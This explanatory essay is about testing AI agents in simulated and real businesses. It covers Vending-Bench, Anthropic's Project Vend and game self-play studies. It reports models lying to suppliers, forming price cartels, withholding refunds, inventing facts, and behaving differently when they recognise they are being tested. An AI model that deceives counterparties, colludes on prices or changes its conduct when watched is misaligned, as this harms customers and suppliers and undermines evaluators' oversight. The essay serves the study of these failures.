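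The shop was an easy case, however, because whether a television had the right resolution was settled before the conversation started, and the simulation only had to reveal it. A simulator has to predict how a neighbour will respond to mobilisation, since that is not yet settled, and wrong predictions would mislead an adviser just as a biased umpire's rulings would.

*Augur* (2026) tested whether simulating the consequences of a product or policy change helps models judge it. The models judged 50 cases, first from the title of the decision alone and then with a simulation of how different people would react over time. The researchers had said in advance that they would count the simulation as helpful if it raised average accuracy by at least six percentage points and, for most models, corrected more answers than it made wrong. The simulation did not meet this standard.

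The results differed between models. GPT-5.2 improved from 46 to 66 per cent, as 15 wrong answers became right and five right answers became wrong. Claude Opus fell from 84 to 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that a simulation helps when a model knows little about a decision and hurts when the answer is already clear. This is plausible, but they tested only a few models and noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

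Real events can also provide the consequences. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs AI agents through weeks of recorded events and reveals the outcomes as they occurred. In one version, the agent receives a note after each simulated day listing its earlier commitments, the results, and figures such as its number of false alarms. In another, three copies of an agent start together, and each day the system accepts only the commitments of the copy that has done best so far. Because the outcomes are real, they are free of simulator error, but recorded history cannot show where another decision would have led.

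A developer could combine the two sources by first testing a simulator on recorded events. If the simulator predicts how governments responded to decisions they actually made, the developer can trust its predictions about other decisions somewhat more. Green's role-plays could serve the same purpose for disputes with a few parties.

### Whether game training helps elsewhere

Even if no engine can imitate the real world, playing games might still teach a model ways of thinking that it can use outside them. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game, rewarding them only for winning. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics and science.

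Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with little training beyond pretraining, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7 per cent. Playing against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play, probably because the model found that opponent's weaknesses and then stopped learning.

Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of mathematics answers. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of mathematics answers. These figures are consistent with a habit carrying over from games to mathematics, but they do not prove that the games produced it.

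The gains were much smaller for models that already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 percentage points, and a model that had already learned to reason step by step improved by 1.4. Much of Qwen's gain may therefore have come from learning to reason carefully, which models can also learn from other kinds of training.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) later reran the published code on the same Qwen model and found a smaller effect. The average score across the same eight sets of questions rose from 33.1 to 37.5 per cent, less than half the original gain. On one mathematics competition the score did not change, and on another it fell from 50 to 45 per cent. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the two teams may have set up their tests differently, and Feng and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own.

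The researchers argue that rewarding only wins cannot separate reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. A poker player may win after thinking "a king usually beats a queen" or after listing the possible cases and calculating the expected gain. Both receive the same reward, but only the second method would help with a mathematics problem. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 rate how general the reasoning was, multiplied the reward by that rating, and added a smaller bonus for reasoning that developed during the game. The average then rose to 43.3 per cent. This method again relies on a judge's opinion, which replays were meant to avoid, but here the researchers could check the result on questions with known answers.

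Training on a wider variety of games also produces mixed results. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100 games that display their maps as grids of text symbols, and compared it with copies of the same model trained on mathematics and on programming.

| Test | Before training | After game training |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning puzzles | 56.0% | 63.5% |
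| Competition mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Software repairs, first set | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Software repairs, second set | 8.0% | 8.9% |

Training on mathematics raised the puzzle score to 62.3 per cent and training on programming raised it to 59.0, so training on games was slightly better than either. The improvement also extended to puzzles that were not games. But the changes in mathematics and software repairs are small enough to be due to chance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained the model on the games only once, so another run might give a different result.

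What transfers seems to depend on the game. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) found that training on games about exploring a space transferred best to other games, and that for some games, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) tested 25 models that can interpret images and found that those that scored high in simple games also tended to do well on real-world visual tasks. This could simply mean that stronger models are better at both. When given a worked example from a game, several models improved at real tasks that involved satisfying constraints but got worse at perceiving fine detail.

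These studies support using games to practise reasoning, but a puzzle has a known answer that a checker can confirm at once. None of them tested whether a model got better at choosing between policies whose results take months to arrive. A developer could test this with a warehouse trial like the one for the beer game, comparing two copies of a model, one trained on games with replayed outcomes and the other on ordinary reasoning problems.

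## A vending business run by AI, in simulation and in reality

AI models have run vending businesses both in simulation and in reality. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published its simulated vending business in February 2025. That spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how well a model's behavior in a simulated business predicts its behavior in a real one.

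### How the simulated business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a language model $500 and a twelve-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The model could search the web, email suppliers and check its money and stock. A second AI agent played a human helper who filled the machine, collected the cash and set the prices. Each action moved the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The model had access to only roughly the last 20,000 words of its history and had to keep notes on anything older.

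The suppliers had the names and products of real companies, but GPT-4o wrote their replies. A formula determined what customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o chose a usual price, a usual number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In simplified form:

units sold = usual sales × [1 − elasticity × (price − usual price) / usual price] × other factors

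Sales also depend on the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products on offer. If a drink usually sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of 2, raising the price by 25 per cent to $2.50 halves sales to five cans and cuts daily revenue from $20 to $12.50. The simulated customers react to prices and variety, but they never haggle or play jokes.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or when the model had failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844.

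Counting unsold stock made the score a poor proxy for business success. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and the accumulating stock raised its score. Only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more than the $500 in cash it started with.

### How long runs went wrong

Every model had runs that failed, typically after one small mistake. The model treated an order as delivered as soon as the delivery date came, told the helper to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Players of the beer game also mishandled goods that were on the way, but by forgetting about them.

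Some models then lost track of the business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to refund an order that had in fact arrived. o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, so nothing happened for about 1,300 messages.

A full memory does not seem to explain these failures. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a longer memory.

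### A full year, with dishonest suppliers

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds problems the company had encountered with real vending machines. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late, send the wrong goods or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Models also have better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. This removes the reward for hoarding, but a model given the closing date gains nothing by ordering stock for the following month or by keeping a customer happy in the last week.

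In a related version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. The table lists the one-year balances and the conduct Andon Labs found in either version. Most of the table comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
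| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00. That supplier matched the false price.

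Newer models did not always behave better. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and had sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and fewer cartels, but lower profits. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had moved back towards the earlier misconduct. Opus 5 then broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

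It is unclear how much lying increased earnings. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie, so a model can do well without lying. But Opus 5.5 did get a discount with the invented soda price, and a reward based on the final balance would reinforce that lie. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice. If simulated suppliers rarely do, training will teach a model that such lies are safe.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

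In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the shop. It also talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and could sell anything they asked for.

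Even this shop was partly simulated. Its customers, goods and losses were real, but Claudius's emails went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A joke about a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular with customers, and Claudius priced them without research and sold them for less than they had cost. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

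Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. When one questioned a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of the shop's customers, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It recovered only after inventing a meeting at which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

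### New models, tools and colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that results improved in the second phase and weekly losses became rare. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites, track customers and collect payment before ordering.

Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but its offers were more realistic.

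A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" overnight. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic noticed that they shared many blind spots. A judge model built from the model it checks could also share that model's blind spots.

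Staff kept finding ways to fool Claudius. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents welcomed the idea until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive.

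The improvement has no single clear cause, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. Its staff had also started to get tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

### Larger businesses with real money

Andon Labs installed seven other machines outside Anthropic, with sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. One café, in Stockholm, lost $6,000 under Google's Gemini before it switched to GPT, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

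In the latest test, from late November 2026, three models each designed and started five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 lost money. The averages below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales by all five businesses |
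|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least. All three models lost money, so one that did nothing would have beaten them. Profit after 77 hours can mislead, as the scoreboard can in *Freeciv*, because a business pays for an advertisement immediately but may gain customers from it later. The businesses would have to run for months before we could tell whether Claude's spending was wasted.

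### Which failures appeared in both settings

The next table compares failures in all versions of the simulation with those in the two phases of Project Vend.

| Failure | Simulation | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on invented facts | Assumed that orders had arrived | Invented a payment account and a colleague |
| Calling in outsiders after a confusion | Reported the daily fee to the FBI | Emailed Anthropic's security team |
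| Charging too little | GPT-4o mini sold many items too cheaply | Sold metal cubes below cost |
| Breaking the law | Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might be illegal, then moved towards it anyway | Accepted an onion contract, then cancelled it when told it was illegal |
| Giving in to bargaining and pranks | Not reported | Discounts, free goods, a false election |
| Missing an unusual opportunity | Not reported | Ignored $100 for a $15 product |
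| Lying to suppliers | Several models | Not reported |
| Fixing prices | Several models | Not reported, and the shop had no AI rivals |
| Handling refunds | Refused most of them | Gave too many |

The simulation was best at revealing failures that a model can produce by itself. Backlund and Petersson had recorded models losing track of the facts and appealing to the authorities, and Claudius soon did both. A developer who had read those logs would have had good reason to watch for similar episodes in the shop.

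The simulation was much worse at revealing what people would do to the model. In the original version, a formula simulated the customers, and nobody could write one that would produce a tungsten cube craze or a disputed election. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far". Its staff were unusual customers too, since many of them were trying to make Claudius misbehave and lost nothing if the shop failed.

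The real and simulated businesses made opposite mistakes with refunds. Anthropic suspects that its agents were too generous because Claude had been trained to be helpful. In the Arena, later Claude models refused to pay strangers. The models may have changed, but the instructions and customers also differed. Under Vending-Bench 2's instructions, only the final bank balance counts, while Claudius dealt every day with colleagues who could complain again. A developer who had seen only one of these settings might have trained the model to correct the wrong fault.

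The comparison between the simulation and the real shop is not controlled. The original simulation tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the real shop opened with Sonnet 3.7, and the lies and cartels come mostly from models released after the second phase of Project Vend. Tools, instructions, customers and running times also differed. The table shows which failures can occur in each setting, but not how often behavior in one predicts behavior in the other.

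### When the model recognises the simulation

A model may also behave differently because it knows that the business is simulated. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It remembered from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and treated complaints as test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

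Suspicion may have made Fable 5.2 overcautious, but its poor result could have other causes, since its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had also done badly, with an average balance of $5,422. Some of the suspicions were reasonable, because Andon Labs openly says that suppliers may cheat or close.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described how Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. This might show how the model treats customers, or only how it treats characters it believes are imaginary.

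A small experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the other direction. peralice gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task.

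Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested is becoming more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model found such awareness had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

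A model can notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Given a random prompt of each kind, a simple classifier using this activity could tell which was the test more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Fable 5.2 may therefore differ from older models mainly in the ability to act on it.

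The effect on an assessment depends on how often a model recognises the test. If *r* is the share of runs in which it does, then:

measured misconduct = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 per cent when it does not, and it recognises four tests out of five. The measured rate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34 = 12 per cent, about a third of the rate real customers would face. If the model instead behaves worse towards simulated people, the test overstates the cheating rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns of both possibilities, so a developer cannot add a safety margin without first measuring the direction of the error.

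A developer might train a model in the simulation by rewarding it for paying fair refunds. If the model can tell simulated customers from real ones, it could earn the full reward by treating the simulated ones well, and nothing in the training would correct how it treats real ones. It could also raise its profits by exploiting the sales formula it remembers, which would be no use in a real shop. Any benefit would then be even narrower than the patchy gains that game training has brought on reasoning tests.

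### What a fair test would require

A fair test would run the same model version in the simulation and in a real vending business, with the same tools, instructions, memory and starting money. The real business should have ordinary customers and real suppliers. The test would need to last at least several months, because a short test rewards a model for not investing. Sales vary by location, so researchers should assign models to machines at random and give each model more than one machine.

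Before the shops open, the researchers should publish the simulation's predictions for each model, including its profit and the probability of specific failures, such as selling below cost in the first month or lying to a supplier. They could then calculate a Brier score for the failure predictions. They should also record the causes of each result. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, points out that a final balance reveals little about why a business succeeded.

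Several models are necessary to learn whether the simulation puts them in the right order. A standard measure of rank agreement is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With eight models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on moves every model by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. If the two orders were unrelated, ρ would still be 0.64 or more about one time in twenty with eight models, and three models would match perfectly one time in six.

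The ranks must also be stable. On the one-year leaderboard, Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the stated margins are $2,094 and $1,181, so their order is weak evidence of which model is better. The researchers would need to do more runs or treat such models as tied.

Andon Labs has developed a tool that could help, which ZenML calls a "digital clone". It copies a real business into a simulation at a given moment, and the two can then run separately. If a clone made on 1 March predicts what the real shop does that month, the simulation has passed a much harder test than matching an average. The clone would start with the shop's real stock, debts and history of complaints, which should also make it harder to recognise as a simulation. The researchers should still search the model's reasoning in both settings for signs that it is treating the setting as a possible test, since a model could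 mistake a real shop for a simulation.

If models rank in the same order by profit in the simulation and in a real business, but the profits themselves differ, a developer could use the simulation to choose a model to run the business but not to forecast its earnings. The developer would need to compare honesty separately, because a model could earn the most in both settings while lying in only one.
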